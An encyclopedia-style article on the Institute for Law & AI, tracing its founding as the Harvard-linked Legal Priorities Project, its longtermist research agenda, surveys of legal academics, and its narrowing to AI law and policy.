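# The Institute for Law &amp; AI and its origins in the Legal Priorities Project

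## What the institute is and how it began

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is a nonprofit think tank that studies how existing law applies to artificial intelligence and what new law AI may call for. Its staff work mainly in Washington, DC, and Cambridge, England. They publish legal analysis, advise legislatures and regulators in the United States and the European Union, and run paid fellowships for lawyers who want to enter the field. Researchers from Harvard University started the organization as the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) to find out which legal questions matter most for the long-term future. AI was one of several subjects it studied until it narrowed its focus to AI alone between 2022 and 2024. It adopted its present name in the winter of 2023–24.

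### The institute today

LawAI had 28 core staff at the end of 2025, up from 20 a year earlier, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The report's team pages list 31 people, including three professors with visiting or non-resident posts. Of the other 28, 19 work on research and policy, counting the director, and nine handle communications, events, operations and the director's office. Twelve outside scholars, most of them at law schools, are research affiliates. The institute planned to grow by half in 2026 and by half again in 2027, to about 42 people and then about 63. By comparison, the Legal Priorities Project had the equivalent of 6.1 full-time staff in 2022, according to its *Annual Report 2022* (2023).

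The institute has two main offices, one in Washington, near Congress, and one in Cambridge, near academic lawyers and within reach of officials in Britain and the EU. It also keeps a postal address in Boston, and in May 2026 it was setting up separate legal entities in the UK and the EU.

LawAI calls itself an "independent think tank" in *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, its description of itself on its website. A think tank studies public policy to improve or influence it, and it usually chooses its own questions and publishes the answers. A university center may do very similar research, but it belongs to a university, which employs its staff and is responsible for its conduct. A law firm owes its clients loyalty and confidentiality, and its analysis serves their interests.

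LawAI's director, Christoph Winter, is also an assistant professor of law and AI at the University of Cambridge, and the institute is publishing a legal commentary in collaboration with the university. LawAI also consults for governments, academia and industry. In 2025, its work for state and federal legislatures included drafting model legislation, reviewing proposed policy and briefing staff on points of law. But it is a separate corporation, and contributions made up 98 percent of its revenue in 2024, according to *Legal Priorities Inc*, a page of tax data in ProPublica's nonprofit database. A legislator who relies on a LawAI memo is therefore taking advice from an organization with its own mission rather than from a hired lawyer.

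In 2020 the founders were considering a formal university affiliation and thought of setting up a center or institute at a leading American or British law school within two years, but the organization stayed independent.

Three teams do the research. The US Law and Policy team, led by Mackenzie Arnold, works on legal questions that American policymakers already face. Much of its work concerns statutory authority, the power that an act of Congress gives an agency or the president. A regulation that goes beyond that power is unlawful, and a court can strike it down. So anyone who wants the federal government to act on AI has to ask whether an existing statute allows it or whether Congress would have to pass a new one. The LawAI memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* starts from the view that a robust national system for tracking and licensing frontier models and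 critical hardware would almost certainly need new legislation. It then examines which parts of such a system the government might be able to carry out with the powers it already has.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, though statutes set different thresholds. Such models are singled out because of concern about future ones. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that as capabilities advance, new models could pose severe risks to public safety, through misuse or by accident. Cullen O'Keefe, a founder of LPP who is now LawAI's director of research, coauthored the paper.

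The US team also works on "compute", the specialized hardware that developers need in large quantities to build and run advanced models. Regulators are interested in compute because it is easier to detect, count and withhold than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, and because unusually few companies make the necessary chips and equipment. The team also studies liability and insurance. Most regulation sets requirements in advance, whereas liability makes someone pay after harm has occurred. The prospect of paying may also lead companies to take more care, and the team studies how well existing liability law and insurance markets would encourage such care without changes.

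The EU Law team, with Emily Gillett as interim director, works mostly on the EU's AI Act, which came into force on August 1, 2024. The act has 113 articles, 13 annexes and 180 introductory recitals, and covers companies at every stage from developer to distributor. The team focuses on a small part of it, the rules for general-purpose AI models and their enforcement. Those rules cover technology with little legal precedent, and the team expects that getting them wrong would do a lot of harm. It is writing the Cambridge commentary on the rules with about a dozen outside contributors. LawAI's *Research* page also lists a German AI safety and security institute among the team's subjects.

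O'Keefe leads the third team, Legal Frontiers, whose work is more speculative. The US and EU teams mostly start from a statute or a current policy debate, while Legal Frontiers tries to anticipate problems that more capable AI would create and to design legal ideas for them before a legislature takes them up. Its main project is law-following AI, the proposal that developers should build AI agents to refuse to break a defined set of laws, even when a user tells them to. An earlier project, Chips for Peace, is a framework for international AI governance. The team has since added work on how governments and the companies they regulate could use AI to automate parts of governing, including regulatory compliance. It expects most of its effect to come from scholars and officials elsewhere who take up its ideas, so it puts considerable effort into workshops as well as papers.

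The institute says that it works with people across political lines and has no party affiliation. It describes its mission as promoting "security, welfare, and the rule of law" in the age of AI. This wording is much plainer than the founders' first description of their purpose.

### The founding

The idea for LPP came out of the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in the fall of 2018. Members of the effective altruism movement use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and working time. When choosing a career or a charity, they typically ask which problems are large, which ones others neglect, and where extra effort would make a difference. LPP's founders asked the same questions about legal scholarship. They wanted to establish a field called "legal priorities research", in which researchers would first determine which problems legal scholars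 ought to work on and then do legal research on those problems.

Their answers relied on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists reason that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, and that their interests count too. They are therefore especially concerned with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Such a disaster would harm everyone alive at the time and prevent any good lives that might have followed, so longtermists consider even a small reduction in its probability very valuable.

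In 2020 the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) accordingly chose to work on advanced AI, synthetic biology, extreme climate change and the design of institutions. Its first research agenda, *Legal Priorities Research* (2021), revised this list four months later. LPP meant to work out whether law is a good tool for reducing these risks and which laws would help, since longtermism alone does not settle either question.

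Jonas Schuett introduced the Legal Priorities Project on August 30, 2020, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He described LPP as "a new EA organization" focused on protecting future generations. Winter, who then held posts at Harvard and at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, led the project. Schuett named three other members of the founding team: Eric Martínez, then at MIT; O'Keefe, then at OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group; and himself, then at Goethe University Frankfurt.

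LawAI now gives a slightly different account, in which Winter and Martínez met at Harvard Law School and launched the project "with the help of" O'Keefe and Jonas Freund (formerly Schuett). The accounts differ in emphasis, and the tax filings do little to settle the difference. They list all four among the officers and directors for 2020, with Winter as president, Martínez as treasurer, Schuett as secretary and O'Keefe as a director. Bradly Condon was also a director until April 2021. ProPublica's data show no pay for any of the five in that first year.

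The current account also leaves out effective altruism, the movement from which the project came, and longtermism, the moral theory that guided its first choice of subjects. It says that the founders set out "to identify the most impactful areas for legal research", looked at problems from pandemic preparedness to institutional design, and became convinced that AI was the highest-priority legal challenge. This is a fair summary of where the organization ended up.

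All four founders remain involved with the institute. Winter is still its director. O'Keefe led OpenAI's Policy Frontiers team before joining the staff. The filings list him as an unpaid board member until September 2023 and as the paid director of research in 2024. Martínez, now at the University of Chicago Law School, and Freund, now a senior research fellow at GovAI, sit on the board.

### Three founding dates

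Accounts of the institute date its beginning to 2018, 2019 or 2020, and each year marks a different event. The Harvard group first discussed the idea in 2018. The founders gave that date within two years of the discussion, so theirs is the account closest in time.

LawAI traces its roots to 2019, when organized work began. In the annual report published in May 2026, Winter recalled "early discussions in 2019" and described the institute as entering its eighth year, which is correct if 2019 counts as the first. The Legal Priorities Project had given a more exact date in its report for 2022, which counted grant applications from the project's "inception in late 2019".

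The project became a public organization in 2020. By the end of August it had registered as a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, a US charity that is exempt from federal income tax and can receive tax-deductible gifts. It had also raised two rounds of funding, held a seminar at Harvard Law School and organized its first summer research fellowship. *Institute for Law and AI*, the EA Forum's reference entry on the organization, gives 2020 as the founding year and places the idea two years earlier. The first tax filing in ProPublica's database is also from 2020, so that year is the only one of the three dates supported by more than the founders' own recollection.

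### From LPP to LawAI

LPP began to change its focus before it changed its name. In its report for 2022, published in May 2023, it told supporters that it would concentrate more on AI risk and US law, but it kept its old name for at least another six months. In August 2023, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $75,000 to the "Legal Priorities Project (LPP)" for a summer fellowship in law and AI, according to the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project — Law & AI Summer Research Fellowship*.

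Posts on the Effective Altruism Forum show that the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) began using the name LawAI publicly after November 28, 2023, and by February 7, 2024. On the first date, Matthijs Maas, a senior research fellow, announced several new publications in *Three new reports reviewing research and concepts*. He described them as part of an LPP series and linked to the project's old website, legalpriorities.org. On the second date, the organization advertised its next summer fellowship as "LawAI (formerly the Legal Priorities Project)".

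The institute has put its new name on older work, so the names on its documents are a poor guide to when the name changed. The recommended citation for Maas's (2023) literature review, *Advanced AI governance*, gives the publisher as the Institute for Law & AI, although the review is dated November 2023 and belongs to a series that Maas was still calling LPP's at the end of that month. LawAI also lists a June 2023 commentary under the title "LawAI's Thoughts on Proposed Updates to U.S. Federal Benefit-Cost Analysis", which would date the change half a year too early.

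The organization never legally changed its name. LawAI's *Privacy Policy* identifies it as "Legal Priorities, Inc. (doing business as the Institute for Law & AI)". The Institute for Law & AI is thus a trade name for the corporation that the founders registered in 2020, which still files its annual tax returns as Legal Priorities Inc.

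## The first research agenda and how it ranked legal questions

The Legal Priorities Project published *Legal Priorities Research* in January 2021 to persuade legal scholars to choose their research questions differently and to suggest some. Ten people wrote the agenda, including all four founders. The first part explains LPP's philosophical assumptions and method. The second covers the subjects that LPP planned to study first, and the third covers two that it left for later. The introduction and the chapters on AI and biology also appear in *Charting a Responsible Future in AI and Biosecurity* (2023), a briefing packet for a US National Academies webinar.

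### Why rank legal questions

LPP's case for ranking research questions by how much good their answers could do depends on how much problems differ in severity. If one problem is a thousand times worse than another, and a year of work would reduce either by the same proportion, the choice of topic matters far more than the quality of the article.

In a 2021 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project*, Winter said that LPP was looking for the biggest problems in the world, not the biggest problems within law, and that law was only the means of dealing with them. He added that ranking legal questions does not require longtermism. A scholar who cared only about people alive today could also rank them, but would probably end up with a different list. Winter asked only that scholars state how they rank questions, why, and on what assumptions.

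LPP's own list depends on both longtermism and some factual assumptions. One is that humanity has developed technologies that could end its history, so people alive today have unusual influence over whether later generations exist. LPP also assumed that present political and economic systems leave future people unrepresented, and concluded that this "calls for fundamental legal change". A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, someone may care a great deal about people in the year 2300 but doubt that a statute passed now would predictably help them.

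Besides existential risk, LPP considered two other kinds of risk. A "suffering risk" is a risk of far more suffering than Earth has seen so far. A "pleasure risk" is a risk that something prevents happiness on the same scale. In the AI chapter's example of a pleasure risk, a few companies capture the wealth that advanced AI produces, and the unequal distribution becomes impossible to change.

To compare problems, effective altruists usually multiply three factors:

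value of one more researcher = scale × tractability × neglectedness

Scale is the good that would come from solving one percent of the problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a one percent increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more researcher would increase the effort. This is 10 percent in a field of ten people and 0.01 percent in a field of ten thousand, so a large problem that many people already study can rank below a smaller one that almost nobody studies. LPP gave similar reasons for prioritizing AI: the risk is very large, law seems to have an important part in reducing it, and there was "surprisingly little legal research" on AI's long-term effects. LPP called its framework flexible and expected to revise it.

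### A worked example

The agenda's AI and biology chapters both include the question of whether existing criminal law already punishes people who raise the risk of an existential accident. The relevant crimes are endangerment offenses, which punish someone for creating a danger even if no harm follows. In Winter's example, an arsonist who sets fire to a house without knowing that someone is inside may receive extra punishment for the danger to that particular life, even if the person escapes unhurt. Lawyers call this concrete endangerment. If the house was empty, the law may still punish the arsonist for taking the chance that someone was there, which is abstract endangerment. Winter thought that building transformative AI without making sure it will not go badly wrong might already qualify as an endangerment offense.

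The scale of the problem is hard to measure. LPP cited the philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 10. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is 1 in 30, about 330 times his figure for natural ones. LPP warned readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers, but used them to show that leading experts thought the probability high enough to take seriously.

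The question also scores well on neglectedness. There was little legal research on AI's long-term effects, though LPP named eight notable exceptions. Six of these had as their lead author either O'Keefe or Maas, who joined LPP's staff the next year.

The project's tractability is doubtful. Ordinary criminal law is nearly useless against an existential catastrophe because nobody would be left to prosecute the offender, but an endangerment offense can apply beforehand. However, LPP's example of an existing provision, Section 221 of the German Criminal Code, would have to be broadened considerably to cover AI development. It punishes a person who exposes someone to a danger of death or serious injury by putting them in a helpless situation or abandoning them in one. An AI developer has done nothing of the kind to any identifiable person. A prosecutor would also have to prove a danger that experts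 disagree about.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on this last factor. Suppose a year's study of endangerment law had one chance in 10,000 of leading to a rule that cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. On average, the study would lower the risk by one in ten million. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the study would save an average of 800 lives, an excellent return on a year's work. If the chance of leading to such a rule were one in ten million, the same study would save less than one life on average. A scholar has little evidence for preferring either guess. Counting future people makes both results larger, but it does not help the scholar choose a project, because it also raises the value of every rival project that would reduce the same risk. LPP acknowledged that "a substantial amount of holistic uncertainty remains"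 after its criteria are applied.

In *Legal scholarship*, The Unjournal, an outside group that organizes public evaluations of research, proposed extending its work to law and listed LPP's agenda among the resources likely to point to high-impact topics. About 18 months later, the group reported in *Curating and evaluating high impact legal research* that it had not gone ahead, mainly because it had found no established legal scholar to help lead the work.

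### The subjects on the list

The AI chapter divides existential risks into accidents, misuse and "structural" risks, such as a race in which companies or states neglect safety to win. It also covers suffering risks and the distribution of AI's benefits. One project on distribution is the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and several colleagues had proposed in 2020. A company that signed it would promise to give away a meaningful part of its profits if they exceeded a substantial fraction of the world's total economic output. LPP asked what other legal mechanisms could serve the same purpose. Some of its other questions look odd coming from an organization that now advises governments, such as when it would be "preferable if governments were unaware of the development of advanced AI systems".

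In synthetic biology, LPP asked how to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty leaves ample room to argue that research has a peaceful purpose, and it has no mandatory verification. Members are supposed to file annual declarations about their research but face few consequences if they do not. The stricter Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to destroy their declared weapons, provides for verification, and allows inspections at another member's request. Even a stronger treaty between states might not be enough, because LPP expected dangerous biological work to come within reach of small groups and individuals.

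The chapter on institutional design also covers endangerment law, but without tying it to one technology. The meta-research chapter is about how legal researchers should make choices, and one of its projects is a framework for deciding whether to tackle a given risk through national law, international law or a comparison of several countries' laws. This decision matters because a scholar who picks the wrong legal system may write a sound analysis that no one with the power to act can use.

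LPP thought space governance and animal law also met its criteria, but it wanted more research before ranking them against the others. In space governance, it proposed comparing ways to prevent an arms race in orbit, from measures that build confidence between rivals to nonbinding codes of conduct and outright bans on weapons. In animal law, it asked whether gradual reform or fundamental legal change would help animals most. LPP considered the answer highly uncertain and recommended a mixture of both. Extreme climate change, one of LPP's four original subjects in 2020, had no chapter in the first edition, but Daniel Bertram wrote one in 2022.

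### What lawyers and the public think

The agenda assumes that the law protects future people too little. Martínez and Winter tested how many others agree. *Protecting Future Generations*, their largest study of experts, surveyed more than 500 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world. Respondents rated how much their legal system protects various groups, and how much it should, on a scale from 0 to 100. The groups included people living in the next 25 years, 25 to 100 years from now, and more than 100 years from now, as well as animals, the environment and artificial intelligence.

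On average, the academics thought that the law gives people in the far future about a third of the protection it should. They wanted those people to have roughly the protection they thought people alive today already receive. The gap between the protection they saw in current law and the protection they wanted was wider for the far future than for any other group in the survey, including animals and people outside the country. The protection they favored also fell with distance in time, but much less steeply than the protection they saw in current law. More than two-thirds saw some legal basis on which future people could sue, according to an automatically generated summary that the EA Forum Team posted.

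The academics also rated how well different areas of law could protect the future. Environmental and constitutional law scored highest, and environmental law scored higher than law as a whole, which cannot be right because law as a whole includes environmental law. Winter called this one of the funniest results and suggested that respondents had fallen for the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific possibility more likely than a general one that includes it. The wording may have contributed. The Environmental Law Institute's *Protecting Future Generations* pointed out that several questions mentioned climate change and environmental law, which people commonly associate with future generations. Winter thought that respondents trusted the law more on climate because experts know how to reduce emissions but not how to make advanced AI safe. The ratings are therefore weak evidence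 of what law can do about AI.

Martínez and Winter then asked similar questions of more than 1,000 adults in the United States, who also thought that the law should do more for the far future. Their paper *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (2022) summarized both surveys and reported that the pattern held across major demographic groups. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations* (2023), they disputed the common assumption that longtermist principles strike most people as strange. They also wrote a cross-cultural study for *The Cambridge Handbook of Experimental Jurisprudence* on how far people in different cultures support rights for future generations. That study matters for their argument because a sample of Americans, or of professors at English-speaking universities, cannot show that a moral view is common to humanity.

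These surveys are good evidence that legal protection for future people has more than fringe support among the groups that Martínez and Winter sampled. They are much weaker evidence about what the law should be, because most people in a society may hold a mistaken moral view, and law professors have no special authority on what we owe future people. Respondents also give up nothing when they choose a higher rating on a scale from 0 to 100. Protecting people a century from now might mean higher taxes, slower drug approvals or less privacy, and someone who gives future people 80 points has not agreed to any of these. A survey would better measure how much respondents care if they had to give up money, or protection for some other group, for each extra point.

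Expert opinion on whether law works is also limited because nobody has yet observed a law's effect on the 22nd century. Martínez, Winter and Piotr Bystranowski planned a more direct test, which the Legal Priorities Project described in its report for 2022. They would give real judges the same cases about catastrophic risk but give different groups different laws, and then compare the rulings. Such an experiment can show whether the wording of a law changes how judges rule, but not whether the rulings reduce the risk.

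In *The Ordinary Meaning of Existential Risk*, Martínez and Winter asked what people understand by the term, a narrower question that a survey is better able to answer. American courts generally give a word its ordinary meaning when a statute does not define it, so evidence of how people use the word bears directly on what the statute requires. The agenda's definition of existential risk includes a dictatorship that uses AI surveillance to suppress opposition forever. If most people take the term to mean extinction, a court might read a statute on "existential risk" too narrowly to cover that case, unless legislators define the term in the statute.

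### The competition on cost-benefit analysis

In 2022 LPP ran a writing competition on how cost-benefit analysis of US federal regulations could take account of existential and catastrophic risks. Presidents have long required federal agencies to do this analysis before issuing major regulations.

Standard methods handle such risks badly, partly because they discount benefits, giving them less weight the later they arrive. For two decades, the White House's guidance to agencies was to use annual discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. A benefit of $1 million a century from now is worth about $52,000 today at 3 percent and about $1,150 at 7 percent. An agency that applies these rates will spend almost nothing to prevent a disaster in the next century.

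Uncertainty makes cost-benefit analysis unreliable even when the disaster could happen tomorrow. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion and lower the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 340 million Americans. Agencies commonly value a statistical life at around $10 million. If the rule lowers the chance by one in a million, it saves 340 lives on average, worth $3.4 billion, and easily passes a cost-benefit test. If it lowers the chance by one in ten million, its benefits are worth $340 million and it fails. No agency can tell those two probabilities apart, so whether the rule passes depends on a guess.

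Alasdair Phillips-Robins won first prize with *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, a paper on how federal agencies should deal with catastrophic risks. The paper grew out of his 2021 summer fellowship at LPP, during which he studied ways to represent future generations in American democracy. Daniel Farber and Michael Livermore shared second prize. Farber wrote about catastrophic uncertainty in the analyses that agencies prepare for new regulations, and Livermore about the review of catastrophic risk.

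The judges included Benjamin Eidelson of Harvard Law School, Arden Rowell of the University of Illinois and Rich Theroux, a retired senior economist from the White House office that reviews agencies' analyses. They read the entries without the writers' names, and LPP's staff took no part in the judging. These precautions mattered because the winner was a former LPP fellow. The judges gave six papers prizes of $2,500 to $30,000, and LPP published the top three. LPP later admitted that timing and coordination problems might keep the results from having the effect it had hoped for.

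### Objections to longtermism in law

In June 2022, LPP and the University of Hamburg held a 30-person conference on longtermism and the law. Verfassungsblog, an academic forum on constitutional law, then published selected contributions as a symposium. LPP counted five of the pieces among its own research, so the symposium is a better guide to how longtermists defend their view than to what their opponents think.

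The most practical objection is that law does not last long enough. Winter told Hear This Idea that 81 constitutions protect future generations but that the average constitution survives only 16 years. Governments may also fail to keep a constitution's promises while it is in force. Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler, who wrote about such protections for both LPP and the symposium, found that the constitutions of Nigeria and South Sudan provided for funds to benefit future generations but that neither country ever created them.

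Winter answered that protection works best when it derives from rights that living people already have, especially environmental rights, and he gave Germany and Brazil as examples. In March 2021, for example, the German Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law violated the freedoms of young complainants because it left too much of the emissions reduction until after 2030. The ruling also helps later generations, but it is based on the rights of people who were already alive. It is much less clear whether courts would extend that reasoning to people living three centuries from now.

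Other critics object to the arithmetic behind the agenda. Some philosophers have pointed out that a high level of existential risk makes each reduction less valuable, because humanity will probably not survive long enough to enjoy the benefit. If the risk of extinction is 10 percent in every century, and each century humanity survives is equally valuable, the expected value of the future is 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …, or nine centuries' worth. Eliminating this century's risk raises the total to ten. The gain is one century whatever the constant risk is, which is large but far below the astronomical figures longtermists usually rely on.

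Longtermists can reply that the risk will not stay constant. If humanity gets through a short dangerous period and becomes very safe afterward, the future may last for millions of years, and surviving this century is worth nearly as much as that whole future. LPP's agenda makes a similar assumption when it describes the present as a very unusual point in history. The disagreement is therefore about whether the danger will pass, and LPP's ranking depends on the answer. If it never passes, the case for putting existential risk ahead of poverty or disease is much weaker.

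Relying on courts to protect future people also raises a democratic objection. Winter thought longtermists might do better in courts than in legislatures, since future people cannot vote and courts exist partly to protect those whom elections leave out. But a minority that sues today can choose its lawyers, correct them and reject a bad settlement, while future people cannot. Judges would be overruling voters based on advocates' own views of what future people want. Winter called the choice of courts an open question.

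Concern for the future can also threaten the rights of people alive now. LPP asked in its agenda whether preventing an existential disaster could justify stronger state surveillance or legal limits on scientific knowledge, and whether such measures would violate civil rights. It left both questions open. If the stakes are large enough, a calculation of expected good can support almost any restriction that slightly reduces the risk.

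In the symposium, Christoph Bublitz and Winter proposed a decision rule called *In Dubio Pro Futura*, "when in doubt, for the future". The name echoes the criminal law principle that a court in doubt must decide for the accused. The rule is more modest than a general duty to maximize the good of future generations, since it would not override clear rights or clear statutes. It would still give judges considerable power, because lawyers on the losing side of a case can nearly always argue that something is in doubt.

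## Why the project narrowed to artificial intelligence

The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) announced its shift toward AI in May 2023, but the shift had started during 2022. LPP had the equivalent of 3.6 full-time researchers that year, so more work on one subject meant less on another. It planned no new major projects on general legal protection for future generations, the subject of its surveys of law professors and the public.

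### The reasons LPP gave

LPP now expected transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, to arrive sooner than it had thought. It cited recent breakthroughs and several kinds of analysis, and admitted that it had not anticipated this change two and a half years earlier. The expected date matters to legal researchers because law changes slowly. A scholar can spend ten years persuading other scholars if transformative AI is 30 years away, but if it is five years away, the only laws that can help are those already in force and those that a legislature could pass soon.

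Lawyers and officials had also begun to pay attention to AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot and OpenAI's GPT-4 followed within four months. LPP thought this attention could lead to good policy, but it worried that officials might recognize AI's power without taking seriously the problem of alignment, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Officials might then pass harmful laws that would be hard to undo.

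Researchers had meanwhile come closer to agreeing on what would reduce the risk. LPP's examples were safety evaluations, in which testers check a model for dangerous behavior, and the regulation of compute. These proposals gave lawyers specific questions to analyze, such as whether a statute lets an agency demand test results. Lawyers have much less to go on when asked how law should respond to existential risk in general.

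LPP's older work had become less promising too. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He was a prominent effective altruist and had funded many longtermist projects, so the scandal damaged the movement's reputation. Afterward, LPP found academics and policymakers less receptive to explicitly longtermist work. It also expected "diminishing returns" from more research on future generations, because it believed it had already made much progress toward showing that legal protection for them is common sense.

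That belief is only partly justified. LPP's surveys had shown that many people favor more protection when they have to give up nothing for it. Another survey of the same kind would probably have added little, but it was still unclear how to turn that support into laws that work.

### What changed in practice

LPP gave US law priority over the law of other countries, reasoning that if transformative AI came soon, an American company would probably build it. Besides compute governance, it listed three subjects that could decide whether an American AI law or lawsuit succeeds:

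- Section 230, a federal statute that shields online services from liability for what their users post.
- The First Amendment, which may limit how far the government can regulate what a model writes.
- The major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance.

LPP did not yet have the staff for this. Its hires in 2022 included Maas for law and AI, José Jaime Villalobos for international law, and Laurens Prins, who worked on biosecurity. Mackenzie Arnold, now head of the US team, had also joined but was away on a judicial clerkship. LPP had advertised four senior research posts early that year and received 79 applications, but it filled only one, with Maas. It hoped to add a senior researcher in US law in 2023 if it could raise enough money.

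LPP also planned to write more reports and primers, which it could finish faster than journal articles and tailor to decision-makers. One was to be a handbook by Maas on 15 approaches to governing transformative AI, with the history, strengths and drawbacks of each. Maas's November 2023 literature review began as a background volume for it. LPP promised to maintain its standards of rigor and keep seeking expert review. But an organization that publishes its own reports also chooses the reviewers and decides whether to act on their objections, so readers have less assurance than they would from a peer-reviewed article.

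LPP also prioritized specific measures over theory. For example, Maas and Winter planned a paper on whether existing law already requires developers of large language models to evaluate their safety. They intended to consider the drawbacks of such duties as well as the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying action against serious harm.

LPP remained cautious about politics. It had little direct experience of policymaking and worried about polarizing the subject, so it decided to support other people's policy efforts rather than start its own.

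### The biosecurity and international-law projects

Prins's biosecurity project was well advanced when LPP announced the change. He had interviewed experts to identify the main sources of catastrophic biological risk and ten intermediate goals for reducing it. He then surveyed people from science, public health, the pharmaceutical industry, law, policy and grantmaking on which risks, goals and decision-makers mattered most. He was writing up the results as an internal report on legal ways to reduce the risk. Villalobos had finished an internal report on using lawsuits to protect the long-term future.

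LPP did not drop biosecurity at once. In June 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended a $170,000 grant for LPP's general support and still described its research as work on "existential risks from artificial intelligence and biosecurity threats". By 2025, biosecurity was no longer part of the organization's main program. The three research teams described in LawAI's report for that year all work on AI, and none has a project on biosecurity, climate change, space or animal law.

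LPP continued its work on international law where it concerned AI. In 2022 it had also worked on more general efforts to protect future people, including a British bill, a United Nations declaration and the Maastricht Principles, which bring together states' existing human rights obligations to future generations. Villalobos, Maas and Winter were close to finishing a paper arguing that international law already requires states to reduce existential risk.

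The international work that LawAI featured in 2025 was narrower. Oxford University Press published Maas's book on the global governance of AI, which grew out of his doctoral thesis and had been under contract since 2022. Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi also wrote an article on AI agents that would follow treaties. International regulatory institutions remained one of the Legal Frontiers team's two lines of work.

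### The Most Important Case Hypothesis

After LPP decided to concentrate on existential risk, it needed a way to judge which laws would reduce that risk. It proposed the "Most Important Case Hypothesis", the idea that a law's net effect on society may depend mostly on how well it handles a few extremely important cases, and much less on how well it handles the average one. A "case" here is any situation the law affects, whether or not anyone goes to court.

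Suppose a legislature is choosing between two rules for AI developers. All the numbers here are invented. Ordinary accidents will cause $10 billion of harm in total, and there is a probability *p* of one catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion of harm. Rule A prevents 90 percent of the ordinary harm but has no effect on the catastrophe. Rule B prevents only 10 percent of the ordinary harm but also lowers the expected harm from the catastrophe by 10 percent. The expected benefits are:

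Rule A: 0.9 × $10 billion = $9 billion

Rule B: 0.1 × $10 billion + *p* × 0.1 × $1 trillion = $1 billion + *p* × $100 billion

Rule A is much better in nearly every situation that anyone will see. But if the catastrophe has a 50 percent chance of happening, Rule B is worth $51 billion, more than five times as much as Rule A. If the chance is 1 percent, Rule B is worth $2 billion, less than Rule A. The two rules are worth the same at 8 percent.

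A legislature could use this result without knowing *p* exactly, since it would only have to decide whether *p* is above or below 8 percent. That decision becomes harder as the catastrophe gets worse. If the harm were a thousand times greater, Rule B would be better whenever *p* is above 1 in 12,500, and nobody can say whether an unprecedented disaster is more or less likely than that. The hypothesis is therefore hardest to apply to the extreme risks that LPP had in mind.

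Worse, a law may make the catastrophe more likely. Strict rules could, for example, drive developers to a country with weaker ones. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that Rule B reduces the expected harm from the $1 trillion catastrophe by a tenth and a 40 percent chance that it increases it by the same amount. On average, Rule B then reduces the expected harm by 2 percent, and it beats Rule A only if the chance of the catastrophe is above 40 percent. If the law is equally likely to help or hurt, the two effects cancel out and the choice depends only on the ordinary accidents.

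LPP hoped that forecasters could estimate how laws would affect particular disaster scenarios. Forecasters usually improve by comparing their predictions with what happened, but they cannot do this for a disaster that nobody survives. They could still practice by predicting earlier steps, such as whether a court will apply a statute to a new kind of AI system. LPP suggested surveying judges, policymakers and ordinary people on how they understand a law's key terms before lawmakers settle the wording. These surveys would give forecasters some evidence about the earlier steps, but not about the probability of the disaster itself.

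The hypothesis is more useful as a check on how lawmakers draft a law. For example, a rule that makes AI developers compensate the people they harm may work well for ordinary accidents. But a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns, so the prospect of paying gives it too little reason to prevent one. A lawyer can find this flaw by imagining the worst case, without estimating its probability. The legislature can then usually add a safety requirement and keep the compensation rule.

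*Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay published by the research organization Forethought, raises another objection. It argues that an exclusive focus on existential risk makes sense only if likely futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless, and that other events can also have effects that last for an astronomically long time. The objection applies more to LPP's use of the hypothesis than to the hypothesis itself, which allows for any extremely important case. LPP planned to judge laws by their effect on existential risk, and it was giving less weight to other ways of changing the long-term future. A constitutional rule that kept power widely shared for centuries might score poorly on that test even if it did a great deal of good.

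LPP called its definition tentative and warned that the hypothesis "may fail entirely". It expected to spend most of its research time on more traditional legal analysis of measures that already looked promising.

### How much the original method explains

In its current account of its origins, LawAI gives a simpler reason for the change, citing the importance of AI and "a clear gap in rigorous legal research" on it, and does not mention FTX.

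Much of this explanation fits the 2021 method, which ranked problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness. Shorter timelines made work on AI more urgent, and clearer proposals made it more tractable. But the sudden attention to AI should have counted partly against it, because it made the work less neglected. LPP's trouble hiring suggests that the work was still neglected, since most of its many well-qualified applicants were very new to its subjects.

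LPP's small team is a better explanation than its method alone for why it gave up its other subjects. A problem that ranks second can still deserve some work, particularly when a researcher has already surveyed the experts. But with fewer than four full-time researchers, LPP could hardly build up expertise in US law while also covering biosecurity and the rights of future generations. The sudden demand for advice on AI made the choice easier.

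LPP's concern about longtermism's reputation explains why it turned away from work on future generations, but not why it dropped biosecurity. After Covid-19, few people needed longtermist arguments to see why preventing pandemics mattered.

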